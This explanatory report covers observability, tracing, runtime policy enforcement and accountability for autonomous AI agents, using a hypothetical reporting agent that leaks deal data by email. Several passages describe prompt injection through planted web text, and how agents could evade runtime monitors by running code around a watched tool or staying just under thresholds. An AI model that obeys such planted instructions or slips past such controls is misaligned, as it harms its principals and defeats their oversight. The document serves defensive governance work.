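# Runtime observability of autonomous AI agents and responsibility for their decisions

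## What do observability and accountability mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, through tools, to reach a goal. For example, a program that handles a billing complaint by looking up the account, reading the old correspondence, issuing a refund and writing to the customer is an agent if the model chooses those steps as it works, rather than following a sequence that a programmer fixed in advance. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent.

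Observability is how well outsiders can tell what a system is doing, and why, from what it emits. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Accountability for an AI agent depends on observability because much of the agent's behaviour is determined at runtime, while it is acting, when the people who designed, tested and approved it have mostly finished their work. Anyone who must answer for the agent's actions therefore needs to be able to find out what it did.

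Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, which would seem to include a thermostat. One of the more recent definitions explicitly mentions language models. They found autonomy in all seven, and understand it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They do not require an agent to have beliefs or desires like a person's. Saying that an agent "chooses" an action in this sense means only that the model's output determines the next action.

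### The agent loop and the reporting agent

An AI agent works in a repeating cycle. Ordinary software first assembles a context, a text containing the task, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a history of what has happened so far. The model reads the context and produces a request to use a tool with particular inputs, such as a database query for last quarter's customers. The model cannot access the database directly, so the surrounding software runs the query and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the updated context and chooses its next step. The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer, or when a person or a program stops it.

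Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give an example that shows why this matters. With one detail added from elsewhere in the same paper (the restricted file), it runs as follows. A manager tells a company's agent to prepare a quarterly report. Call it the reporting agent. It does four things:

1. It reads customer records in the company's sales database.
2. It opens a restricted file about a pending deal.
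3. It fetches competitors' prices from the web.
4. It emails the finished report to an address outside the company.

The agent's permissions allowed each of these steps. The company may still have just sent confidential deal information to a stranger, because steps that are harmless on their own can add up to a violation.

Kaptein and colleagues call the sequence of steps in one run an execution path. They write it as P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), where each step s consists of an action type, an input and an output. The action may be a call to the language model, a call to a tool, or a handover to another agent, which then produces its own path. A trace is the stored record of such a path. Whoever builds the system decides how finely to divide the run into steps. If an engineer logged "prepared report" as a single step, the trace would not show that the agent had accessed the deal file.

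Most of the difficulty arises because the path isn't fixed beforehand and its steps affect one another. The same agent with the same task may take a different path next time, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands. As an example of how steps affect one another, whatever the reporting agent read in the deal file was in its context when the model composed the email. A tester who ran the agent the week before might have seen it produce a good report without opening that file.

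### What an agent consists of

A convenient inventory comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which publishes guidance for organisations that want to deploy agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) breaks an agent into eight components, which for the reporting agent might look like this:

- Model: the language model that interprets the task and produces each next step.
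- Instructions: standing text that gives the agent its role and limits, such as "you prepare financial reports for the sales division".
- Memory: information that the agent can retrieve during a run or from earlier ones, perhaps last quarter's report and the list of people who received it.
- Planning and reasoning: the model's trained ability to set out a series of steps for a task.
- Tools: the database query, the file reader, the web browser and the email function. Another agent can also serve as a tool.
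- Protocols: standard ways of communicating with tools and with other agents. The Model Context Protocol, for tools, is one.
- Controls: access controls, which limit what the agent can see and use; guardrails, which check its behaviour; and requirements for human approval.
- Logging and monitoring: the machinery that records actions and decisions across all the other components.

IMDA added the last two to its list of core components only in the version of May 2026.

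IMDA describes two ways in which agents built from the same parts can differ. Action-space is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that can only read files but may search them in any order has a small action-space and a fair amount of autonomy. The reporting agent has a lot of both, because it can access internal data and the open web and email people outside the company, and its only instruction was to prepare a report. If the company had given it a fixed procedure or required a person to approve every external message, it would have had less autonomy with the same action-space.

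That much freedom was fairly rare in early 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on nearly a million tool calls made by customers' agents running on Claude, the company's model. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so the reporting agent's last step would count as one. These figures deserve some caution because Claude itself did the classifying and "involved in some way" is a generous standard. The study also counted individual calls, so a long coding session carried far more weight than a short errand.

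The amount of work agents do has since grown beyond what people can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees still direct these agents, so the ratio doesn't measure unsupervised work, but it suggests that much of the supervised work goes unread. OpenAI's estimates measure unsupervised work more directly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. More than half of these tasks still failed or needed a person's help.

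### Who stands behind the agent, and who decided to send the email

Building and running an agent usually involves several organisations. The developer makes the underlying model. A platform provider hosts models and offers the environment in which others build. The system provider builds the agent itself from a model, tools and instructions, and tool providers run the outside services it calls, such as web search or email. The deployer puts the agent into use, and the user gives it tasks. These roles come from IMDA, which notes that one organisation can fill several of them. For example, a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both system provider and deployer.

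An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf and under whose authority it acts. In the example, the manager is the user, and the company is both the deployer and the principal, because the manager requested the report as part of the company's business. The term comes from law and economics, where an agent acts for a principal, as an attorney does for a client. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the law on these relationships, including its rules on scope of authority and delegation to sub-agents, is valuable for analysing AI agents. However, calling an AI system an agent does not make it an agent in the legal sense.

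None of the people involved ever considered sending this report, with what it contained, to that outside address and approved it. The manager asked for a report without mentioning sending it anywhere. Someone in the company's IT department gave the agent access to email, probably with quite different messages in mind. The system provider wrote the instructions, and may have included a line about delivering finished work to "stakeholders". The email service sent the message as instructed. The developer trained the model whose output contained the address, and has very likely never heard of the manager. If any one of these contributions had been missing, the email might not have gone out.

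Who decided to send the email depends on why the agent sent it. If the manager knew that the agent mailed its reports to an outside consultant every quarter, the instruction to prepare one was in effect an instruction to send it, and the manager decided. But the address might have come from an old customer record, which the model mistook for a distribution list. Or it might have come from a competitor's web page, where an attacker had planted text telling any visiting agent to forward its work. (Kaptein and colleagues describe such an attack through a support ticket.) The email is identical in all three cases, so only somebody who can reconstruct the run can tell which one occurred.

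An agent may even act without a starting instruction. In December 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that its "dots" were on by default in the version of ChatGPT for large companies. Dots are assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and look for ways to help before anyone asks. An investigator examining such an agent's actions may find a standing permission and a general purpose but no particular request.

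### Recording, monitoring, observability and enforcement

People in the field often use these four words interchangeably. IMDA, for instance, treats logging and monitoring as one component and describes guardrails as both monitoring and constraining. But the activities can be done separately, and a company that has bought one may believe it has bought the others.

Recording means storing what happened. If the company keeps a trace of the reporting agent's run, an investigator can see a month later that the agent opened the deal file before it wrote the email, even if no one has looked at the trace until then. Monitoring means watching the signals, with software or people, to notice trouble. For example, a monitoring program might raise an alarm whenever an agent accesses restricted data and then contacts an outside address. It can do this without keeping a lasting record.

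Observability is a property of the system, while recording and monitoring are things people do with it. A system can produce a large record and still have low observability. Suppose a trace shows that the agent called the email tool at 14:03 and that the call succeeded, but omits the attachment and the recipient. The company cannot tell what the agent sent or to whom. The "why" in the definition is even harder to establish because, as IMDA warns, the model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

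Observability also depends on who is observing. Anthropic can follow whole workflows in its own coding product. For agents that customers build on its models, it cannot reliably link separate requests into one session, so it cannot reconstruct the sequence of actions. The developer of the reporting agent's model might well be in the same position. It would see a request to read a file and a request to send an email, with no reliable way to connect them, while the company that deployed the agent could see the entire sequence.

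Enforcement means acting on the run itself by blocking a step, pausing it, or passing it to a person for a decision. A check built into the running system for this purpose is called an embedded safeguard. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a check made before an action executes can prevent a violation, whereas one that examines the log afterwards can only detect it. If the alarm about the reporting agent reaches the security team one minute after the email has left, the monitoring has worked, but the deal information has still leaked. Conversely, a blunt rule against all external email would have stopped the leak even if nobody understood what the agent was doing.

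### Causing, answering, deserving blame and paying

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things, and arguments about AI agents often go wrong because two people are answering different ones.

Causal responsibility concerns the question of what brought about the outcome. The causes of the leaked report include the manager's request, the email permission, the instructions, the model's output and possibly an attacker's web page. A good trace bears most directly on this question.

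The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever is entitled to ask. The actor has a duty to explain and justify to the forum what happened, and may face consequences. The manager may have to account to a director, the company to a regulator or to the client whose deal leaked, and the system provider to the company under their contract. Each forum can ask different questions and impose different penalties. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. The reporting agent is a poor candidate for accountability. Anyone can ask it why it sent the email, and the model will produce a fluent answer, but a reprimand or a fine means nothing to it, and if the company switches it off, the company bears the loss.

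Moral responsibility concerns who deserves praise or blame. It ordinarily requires that a person knew, or should have known, roughly what they were doing and had some control over it. A person can be accountable without being to blame, or the reverse. A head of department who took every sensible precaution may still have to explain what happened to the board, while the engineer who noticed the overbroad email permission, said nothing, and has since left the company is to blame but accountable to nobody.

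Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty. It depends on the jurisdiction, and the law sometimes makes a company pay for harm even when no individual was at fault. The client whose deal leaked might therefore recover its losses from the company even if no employee chose to send anything. If neither the employees nor anyone else meets the conditions for blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which harm has occurred but no person is responsible for it.

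## What does governing an agent's components cover, and what does it miss?

The usual way to prevent an incident like the leaked report is component-based governance, which means assessing and restricting an agent's parts, mostly before the agent runs. For the reporting agent, this would include testing the model, vetting the email service, limiting which files the agent can open, and writing instructions about confidentiality. These measures prevent a great deal of harm, and some of them do so more reliably than monitoring could. However, they deal badly with rules about the order of an agent's actions, such as the one the reporting agent broke.

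### How organisations govern the parts

Much of the work concerns permissions. IMDA recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the tools and data that its task requires. A coding assistant with access to current software documentation, for instance, may not need to search the web. IMDA also prefers enforcing limits in the surrounding software to writing them into the prompt. If an agent must never change a database, the company should configure the database tool to block changes, because a model may not follow an instruction. IMDA suggests letting agents connect only to listed, trusted servers when they use tools run by other organisations. It also suggests limiting the memory that agents can share with each other.

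Before deployment, testers check whether these limits hold. In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent that answers questions about the business of City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. Knovel used seven accounts with different access rights to ask about four areas of the business, moving gradually towards information that the account's holder wasn't entitled to see. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. It also gave the agent partly correct versions of the agent's own instructions to see whether it would complete them.

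A test result applies only to the version tested, so a company also needs to know which version is running. Quessadda-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, adapts an old practice from software engineering to track this. Every prompt, tool, model and policy becomes a configuration item with numbered revisions. An edit always creates a new revision and leaves the old one unchanged. A "release baseline" lists the exact revisions that make up the deployed system. If a supplier changes the email tool, the company can look up which agents depend on it and review those again. Quessadda-Vial built a working version and showed that it could represent agents from three software frameworks in a common form. This is evidence that the record-keeping is feasible, but not that it reduces incidents. Quessadda-Vial also insists on separating the configuration from any execution of it.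 The reporting agent's owners could use a baseline to find out exactly which prompt and model it had on the day of the leak, but not why it opened the deal file.

### Singapore's risk register

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has gone further than most in turning this into a procedure. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the agency's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which covers risks from an agent's components, design and capabilities. The components are the model, instructions, tools and memory. Design includes how agents connect to one another, what access each has, and how the organisation monitors them. Capabilities are what an agent can do, such as run code, search the internet or make payments. Khoo and colleagues include capabilities because many tools do the same thing, and one tool can do many things.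 Rules written for each tool would be out of date almost immediately.

A central team keeps a register of risks. Each entry needs a source (a component, a design choice or a capability), a failure mode and a resulting harm. For each new agent, the developers score the applicable risks from one to five for impact and likelihood, and discard those below the organisation's threshold. The remaining risks come with recommended controls. Some are compulsory, the team may adapt others, and some are only for high-risk systems.

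One worked example is a hypothetical agent that searches the web and compiles research, to which 38 risks apply. The risk that a malicious website will plant instructions scores four for impact and five for likelihood, above the imagined company's thresholds of three and four. Applying these thresholds leaves ten risks, with 17 associated controls. For a second hypothetical agent, which writes and deploys web applications, 25 of 48 risks remain, partly because its owner has chosen a stricter threshold.

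The reporting agent would do fairly well under this procedure. Its ability to read internal files and its ability to write to outsiders would each bring their own risks and controls, but the leak came from using the two together. Khoo and colleagues list "combinatorial risks", which arise when two or more capabilities interact, among the risks that commonly remain after a team has applied all the controls. They also say that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically, so it's unclear how large the remaining risk is.

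### What component-based governance does well

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues that an agent's reliability depends above all on how engineers divide it into parts and control the connections between them. The paper's example is an agent that investigates faults in electric service vehicles. When a battery overheats, the agent can freely read sensor data and run simulations, but the only command it can send to the vehicle is a reversible power reduction with a capped setting. If the model reasons badly about the battery, the parts around it keep the error from causing an accident. Separating the parts also makes faults easier to locate and lets engineers strengthen one part without disturbing the rest.

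Restrictions like these act before any harm occurs, and they work no matter how confused or manipulated the model is. Monitoring is less reliable because it has to distinguish bad emails from good ones.

Governing components also gives each supplier a task it can finish, whereas no supplier could anticipate every run of every agent that uses its product. The developer of the reporting agent's model can test how easily planted text misleads the model without knowing about the manager or the deal. The email provider can secure its service, and the deployer can decide who gets access to what. The EU's AI Act similarly sets separate duties for models and for systems.

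Many checks need doing only once. A bank that has vetted a document reader can let twenty agents use it. Kaptein and colleagues also make this point, although their paper mainly argues for control at runtime. Three of the eight example policies they discuss depend only on the agent, and the company can check them before a task begins: whether the agent still matches its registered version, whether someone has documented its purpose and owner, and whether it is running within permitted hours. Repeating these checks at every step would waste effort.

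### When every step passes and the run fails

The other five policies depend on what happens during the run. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $100 on each purchase and up to $250 a day. The agent makes three $90 purchases in one day. A check on each purchase approves all three, even though the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

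They call this a compositional policy violation, in which every step satisfies the rule that applies to it but the run as a whole breaks the policy. A more accurate check on each purchase would not help, because no single purchase is wrong and the check does not include their total.

Their insurance examples are more realistic. In one, an insurer requires a manager's approval before quoting for any customer with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. One agent reads a document showing $210,000, and the next checks the limit and lets the application through. Then another document arrives with a further $75,000 claim. The agent that processes it records the claim correctly but doesn't have the approval rule, so the insurer issues an automatic quote to a customer with $285,000 of losses.

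In another example, the insurer's policy sends any application with three or more irregularities to a senior person. An application arrives with four. One component resolves an inconsistent address, another removes a past loss as a duplicate, and a third dismisses a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. The routing step counts one irregularity and doesn't escalate. Kurady and colleagues regard this as a violation because the components together made a decision that belonged to the router. That depends on treating each removal as a judgement. If the address and the duplicate were plain errors with one right answer, the application only ever had two real irregularities and nobody needed to escalate it. A rule about the whole run therefore needs to define what it counts, and people may disagree about the definition.

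These cases are constructed, so they show that such violations are possible but not how common they are. But the basic point has wide support. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which proposes an architecture for software built around agents, also pairs checks on single actions with an evaluation of the whole trace. It adds that some of these evaluations will involve situations too ambiguous for anyone to judge with certainty. IMDA, whose guidance is mostly about components and design, accepts that safeguards configured in advance may not catch every risk, and that testing agents one at a time cannot predict how they will behave together.

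### Policies on paths

Kaptein and colleagues offer a general way to write down rules of this kind. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, with whatever the organisation has registered about it. P is the path so far, and s\* is the proposed next action, including its inputs. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about the whole organisation, such as which agents have opened which kinds of data. The function returns the probability, between 0 and 1, that the proposed action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same number, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision. Software that evaluates the function before each action can block the action or ask a person to decide.

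For the reporting agent, a simple policy would return 1 if the agent proposes an email to an outside address and has already opened a restricted file, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the company labels its data from 1 to 5 for sensitivity, with customer records at 2 and the deal file at 5. A graded policy could divide the highest label the agent has read by 5. An outside email would then score 0.4 if the agent has read only customer records, and 1 if it has opened the deal file.

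Access control is a special case of this scheme. Its function returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list of permitted actions, and 1 if it isn't. The result doesn't depend on the path, the details of the action or the shared record. An agent with permission to send email therefore gets the same result whether it has just been reading press releases or the deal file.

Prompting falls outside the scheme. An instruction such as "never send deal information outside the company" makes bad paths less likely by changing the text the model reads, but no part of the system checks a proposed email against the instruction. If the model fails to follow it, whether through its own error or because of a planted message, the email tool still sends the email.

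When several policies apply to the same action, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Kaptein and colleagues describe v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. If ten policies each return 0.05, the combined score is about 0.40, so the software might block an action that none of the ten policies would have blocked alone. They acknowledge this and recommend running new policies in a mode that only logs the scores before letting them block anything. The formula also gives the right probability only if the violations are independent. If all ten scores are responses to the same suspicious attachment, the true probability could be as low as 0.05.

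The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that builds software of this type. Even in Kyvvu's product, the scores serve as rough indications of severity, because nobody has yet calibrated them against real violations. These limits don't affect the logical point that a rule about earlier steps needs information about those steps, but they do mean the paper can't show how much an organisation would gain from such rules.

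### The reporting agent in numbers

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the company runs the reporting agent 1,000 times. The agent emails someone outside the company in 400 of these runs, and in 20 of those 400 it opened the restricted file first. Company policy forbids outside email after opening that file, so those 20 runs violate it.

If the company removes the agent's permission to send outside email, it prevents all 20 violations, but it also stops 380 other runs in which the agent would have sent an unobjectionable report to someone who was supposed to get it. A rule on the path, which blocks an outside email only if the agent has opened the file, prevents the same 20 violations and stops only those 20 runs. An instruction in the prompt stops no runs. It might reduce the violations from 20 to, say, five, but the company wouldn't know in advance which five would remain, and nothing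 would prevent them.

Kaptein and colleagues conclude that no amount of access restriction can enforce a policy that depends on earlier steps. Strictly speaking, that is too strong, since removing the email permission does enforce the policy. But access control can't enforce it without affecting the other 380 runs. A company could also withdraw the email permission automatically as soon as the agent opens the file. That would be a path rule, because the permission would depend on the path, though most people would still call it access control.

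The figures also make the path rule look more precise than it is. The rule reacts when the agent has opened the file, even if the email contains nothing from it, which may have been the case in some of the 20 runs. It also relies on someone having labelled the file as restricted. If the agent had found the same deal information in an unlabelled copy in four of the 20 runs, the software would not have classified those runs as violations and would have let the emails through.

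### Two agents and an information barrier

When there is more than one agent, even a complete record of one agent's path may not be enough. Financial institutions use information barriers, which keep people who know about confidential deals apart from people who trade, so that nobody trades on inside information.

Kaptein and colleagues imagine an institution with one agent on each side. The advisory agent reads data about a pending deal, as its work allows. It then asks the trading agent for help with a task, which its permissions also allow. The trading agent answers from the data available to it. Its answer may contain information related to the deal, and the advisory agent now holds that information alongside the restricted data. Each agent has followed every rule that applied to it, and together they have breached the barrier. (Information could easily flow in the other direction too.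 If the advisory agent asks for the trading history of one obscure company, the question is itself a hint.)

The advisory agent's path shows that it read the deal data and delegated a task, but not which data the trading agent has had access to, so the policy function also includes Σ, the shared record. When the advisory agent opens the deal data, the software records that it has been on one side of the barrier. If the agent later proposes an action that involves the other side, the policy returns 1.

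Keeping such a record accurate is itself an engineering problem, because updates can lag behind the actions when many agents act at once. Kaptein and colleagues say that Kyvvu's product could miss some breaches of a barrier for this reason.

### Why not design the dangerous paths out?

A sceptic could reply that all of this is a complicated way to make up for bad design, and that if the reporting agent doesn't need the deal file, the company should not have given it access. In the example, if none of the 1,000 reports needed the file, withdrawing access would prevent all 20 violations without blocking any reports, which is a better result than the path rule achieves.

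IMDA gives this reply a good deal of support. It points out that some tasks suit a fixed workflow better than an agent, and recommends several narrow agents over one with unrestricted access. At OCBC's private bank, for example, agents help to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. Each has a small task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and starts only when a predefined workflow calls it. People make the decisions. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, goes further with its payroll agent. Salaries and bank details stay inside a protected hardware environment, and the agent works with meaningless reference codes in place of employees' details. The agent can't email someone's salary to a stranger, whatever sequence of actions it takes, because it never has the salary. Terminal 3 does check each action during the run, but against limits that the human resources director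 sets beforehand, which doesn't require knowing the path.

Separation can also work where the file has a legitimate use. Suppose another 40 runs open the deal file to prepare reports for directors who are entitled to see it. Withdrawing all access would spoil those reports. The company could do better than the path rule with ordinary permissions, by running one agent that can read the file but not email outsiders, and another that can email outsiders but not read the file. The 40 internal reports and the 380 harmless external ones would go ahead as before, and even the 20 troublesome reports might go out, without the deal information.

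This solution requires knowing at the start which kind of report each request needs. That is easy if managers fill in a form, but much harder if they type a sentence and leave the rest to the agent, as the manager in the example did. The information barrier raises the same difficulty. A bank could forbid the advisory agent from ever contacting the trading agent, but that would also block every harmless exchange, such as a request for yesterday's closing prices. A rule that uses the shared record would allow such exchanges until the advisory agent opens data on a deal.

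Narrow agents and fixed workflows also don't remove the problem by themselves. The insurer in Kurady and colleagues' example already had a fixed workflow made up of narrow components, and the violation arose between them. One possible fix is to check the limit last, after all the documents have arrived. Kurady and colleagues reply that this works for one quantity but not for several that become final at different steps. Their reply isn't entirely convincing, because a check just before the insurer commits itself could recompute all of them. But that check would have to use information from the whole run, which is what they recommend anyway. The remaining disagreement is mainly over whether to call it good workflow design or runtime governance.

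The sceptic also argues that a runtime layer is one more component, and somebody has to make sure it works. Besanson (2026) proposes such a layer in *SARC* and acknowledges that if the people who write the rules overlook a type of harm, auditors can check the system very thoroughly against the wrong specification. In a simulated purchasing task, the system committed no violations of its strict limits when the rules were perfectly accurate and enforcement was reliable. When Besanson introduced errors into the rules and failures into the enforcement, violations returned roughly in line with those faults. The results suggest that the quality of the layer matters a great deal, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform in a real company, because the data were artificial and the design was Besanson's own.

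Kaptein and colleagues list further weaknesses of their approach. If the software that evaluates the policies fails, the company must either stop all its agents or let them run without control. An attacker who takes over that software could have it approve anything. An agent that can write and run code might send an email without using the email tool that the software watches. An agent might also learn to stay just under the thresholds while still reaching a forbidden result. Kaptein and colleagues consider this unlikely with the agents of early 2026, but call that assumption fragile.

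The proposed remedy for the code problem is to restrict the agent's ability to run code, or to confine the code to a controlled environment. Both are component controls, so the path rule can't work without component-based governance. It also needs accurate file labels and an up-to-date register of agents, which come from the same routine work. It therefore makes sense to first remove dangerous combinations by design wherever the business can do without them, and then write path rules for combinations that are usually harmless but occasionally harmful. An organisation can find out how many violations fall into that second group only by recording what its agents do.

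## What should be recorded while an agent runs, and how far can the record be trusted?

An investigator looking into the leaked report would first want to know where the outside address came from. A trace can help only if someone decided beforehand to record the right details. Even then, the company might have altered the trace, or the agent might have done something the trace didn't record.

### The contents of a usable trace

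Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, set a minimum of four kinds of record: changes in the agent's state (such as starting, escalating or finishing), its actions, its decisions and escalations, and its exchanges with the people who oversee it. For the reporting agent, a trace detailed enough to explain the email would contain:

- Agent identity: an identifier that belongs to this agent alone, and the version that was running.
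- Principal and authority: who made the request, on whose behalf, and which grant of permission covered it.
- Model and prompt version: the exact model that responded, and the revision of the standing instructions.
- Tool calls: the time, full arguments and full result of each. For the email, the arguments are the recipient, the text and the attachment.
- Rule decisions: each check on a proposed action, with the version of the rule and the outcome, including checks that let the action through.
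- Human approvals: who answered, when, what the software showed them and what they replied.
- Handoffs: which other agent received a task, with what authority, and where to find its own trace.

Approvals need to be recorded in more detail than people tend to expect. Cheng and colleagues print an illustrative log from an agent that writes emails for a company. The software sends a draft to a person for approval, who replies with a correction to the date of an event. If the log contained only "human review completed", nobody could later tell whether the person had corrected the draft or simply approved it. The log also shows that a language model decided when to ask for approval, after finding an entry that confirmed the draft existed. A mistake by that model could have caused the approval to be skipped, so its decision should be recorded too.

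### Spans and the reporting agent's trace

Engineers usually build traces out of spans. A span is the record of one operation, with a name, a start and end time, and whatever details the engineer attaches. Every span in a run carries the same trace identifier, its own identifier, and the identifier of its parent, which is the span that started it. Software can use these identifiers to assemble the spans into a tree, even if they come from several machines. When an agent hands a task to an agent on another server, it has to pass on the trace identifier too. Otherwise the second agent's spans form a separate trace, and engineers have to guess how the two are connected.

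A short trace of the reporting agent might begin with the facts that apply to the whole run. The trace identifier is 7f3a. The agent is reporting-agent, version 12, using revision 31 of its prompt and a named version of the model. Manager 418 made the request on behalf of the sales division, under grant d-207, which covers reading company files and sending email. The steps follow, leaving out the model calls between them:

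| Span | Parent | Time | Operation | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 14:00:02 | Run agent | "Prepare the quarterly report" | Finished at 14:03:09 |
| 2 | 1 | 14:00:10 | Query sales database | Customers, last quarter | 1,204 records, sensitivity 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 14:00:48 | Read file | Pending deal | 18 pages, sensitivity 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 14:01:30 | Fetch web page | Competitor's price list | Full text of the page |
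| 5 | 1 | 14:03:01 | Check rule | Outside email under grant d-207 | Permit (rule revision 4), no approval needed |
| 6 | 1 | 14:03:02 | Send email | Address, message, attached report | Email service accepted it |

The investigator can now search the stored results for the recipient's address. If it occurs only in the price list, beside a sentence telling visiting agents to forward their work, an attack is the likely explanation. If it occurs only in a customer record, the model probably mistook that record for a distribution list. If it occurs in both, the trace shows what the model had read but not which copy of the address it used. Span 5 shows that nothing stopped the email because the rule checked the agent's permission but not the deal file.

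The source of the address can also change how the incident is classified. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. This is voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. It counts actions that result from an attacker's planted text as instructed, so it doesn't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. Without the text of the price list, the company couldn't tell whether this was a control incident.

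### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

A run is hard to follow from one supplier's software to another's if every supplier names these fields differently. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for traces and similar data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to operations such as invoking an agent or executing a tool. It also defines fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the data source, the model, and the amount of input and output text.

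Some of these fields are less reliable than they look. The recorded provider may be wrong, because several companies offer models through the same interface as OpenAI's. OpenTelemetry suggests also checking the server address and the model names in both the request and the response.

Software that follows the conventions records the agent's instructions and the chat history only if the operator opts in. A company that keeps the defaults may therefore have a tree of spans but not the text of the price list. The fields for invoking an agent also don't cover the principal, the grant of authority or human approvals, so a company has to add its own fields for these.

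The conventions were still unfinished in late 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June, and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. In October, *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* (Fngi, 2026) still described them as in development, with the part on how several agents work together among the less mature. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field. Fngi warns that a dashboard that filters on an old field name can miss data after an update without producing an error. The company's alarm for restricted files could stop going off if it depended on such a filter.

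Adoption is growing all the same. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta in October that exports agent traces in OpenTelemetry's format to customers' tools. Connecting other software takes more work, because someone has to find where each framework performs its operations and match those operations to OpenTelemetry's conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes how a team of AI agents did much of this work while engineers reviewed the plan and the resulting code.

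### Agent identity and delegation

The entry "reporting-agent" in a trace is useful only if no one else could have produced it. If the manager had given the agent their own email password, the email service's records would show the manager as the sender of the report, just as if the manager had typed it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, says that people commonly give agents their own credentials. An agent that runs on someone's computer under that person's account creates the same problem.

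API keys, the fixed codes that programs use to access a service, are little better. Anyone who has the key can use it, so if five agents share one, the service can't tell them apart. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The credentials should expire quickly and allow only limited access. Existing standards can do much of this inside a company, but consumer agents are harder to identify because a shop's website may not be able to tell a customer from an agent that has the customer's password.

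A separate identity still doesn't show that the principal wanted the action. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from CISA and partner agencies, describes how attackers could use an overprivileged agent to approve payments while the audit log looked normal. Every entry would correctly identify the agent. Two industry coalitions told NIST, in comments summarised by Kotz, that logs need to distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. In the example, the log would need to store the manager's actual words next to the email, to show that the request never mentioned sending anything.

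Sub-agents make attribution harder. Suppose the reporting agent creates a price agent to collect competitors' prices, and the price agent calls a translation agent. If each passes on its full credentials, the translation agent can send email as the reporting agent. But if each uses only its own identity, the last service in the chain receives a request from the translation agent with no indication that it was made on behalf of manager 418. NHIMG, an industry group that works on software identity, argues that the usual methods of delegating authority don't fully solve this problem after a second handoff.

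A better handoff would add the receiving agent to the recorded chain and give it fewer permissions than the agent that called it. The translation agent's credential might list the chain as manager 418, reporting agent, price agent, translation agent, and allow it to translate one page within the next ten minutes. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to pass this information along while narrowing permissions. But if any participant, such as a service the price agent calls, doesn't read the token, later records lose the connection to the manager.

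An agent that acts without a fresh request needs some other record of its authority. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a system called AgentBound, in which the owner signs a "standing delegation" that sets the agent's maximum scope, schedule and expiry date. The agent can't act on the delegation directly. Before each cycle of work, the system uses the delegation to issue a short-lived permission that also identifies the latest version of the owner's rules. An investigator could then establish which delegation and rules applied at the time, but not whether anyone had considered the particular action.

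### What NIST had produced by late 2026

NIST launched its main programme on agents in February 2026 (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). The programme supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Its planned guidelines are voluntary (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026).

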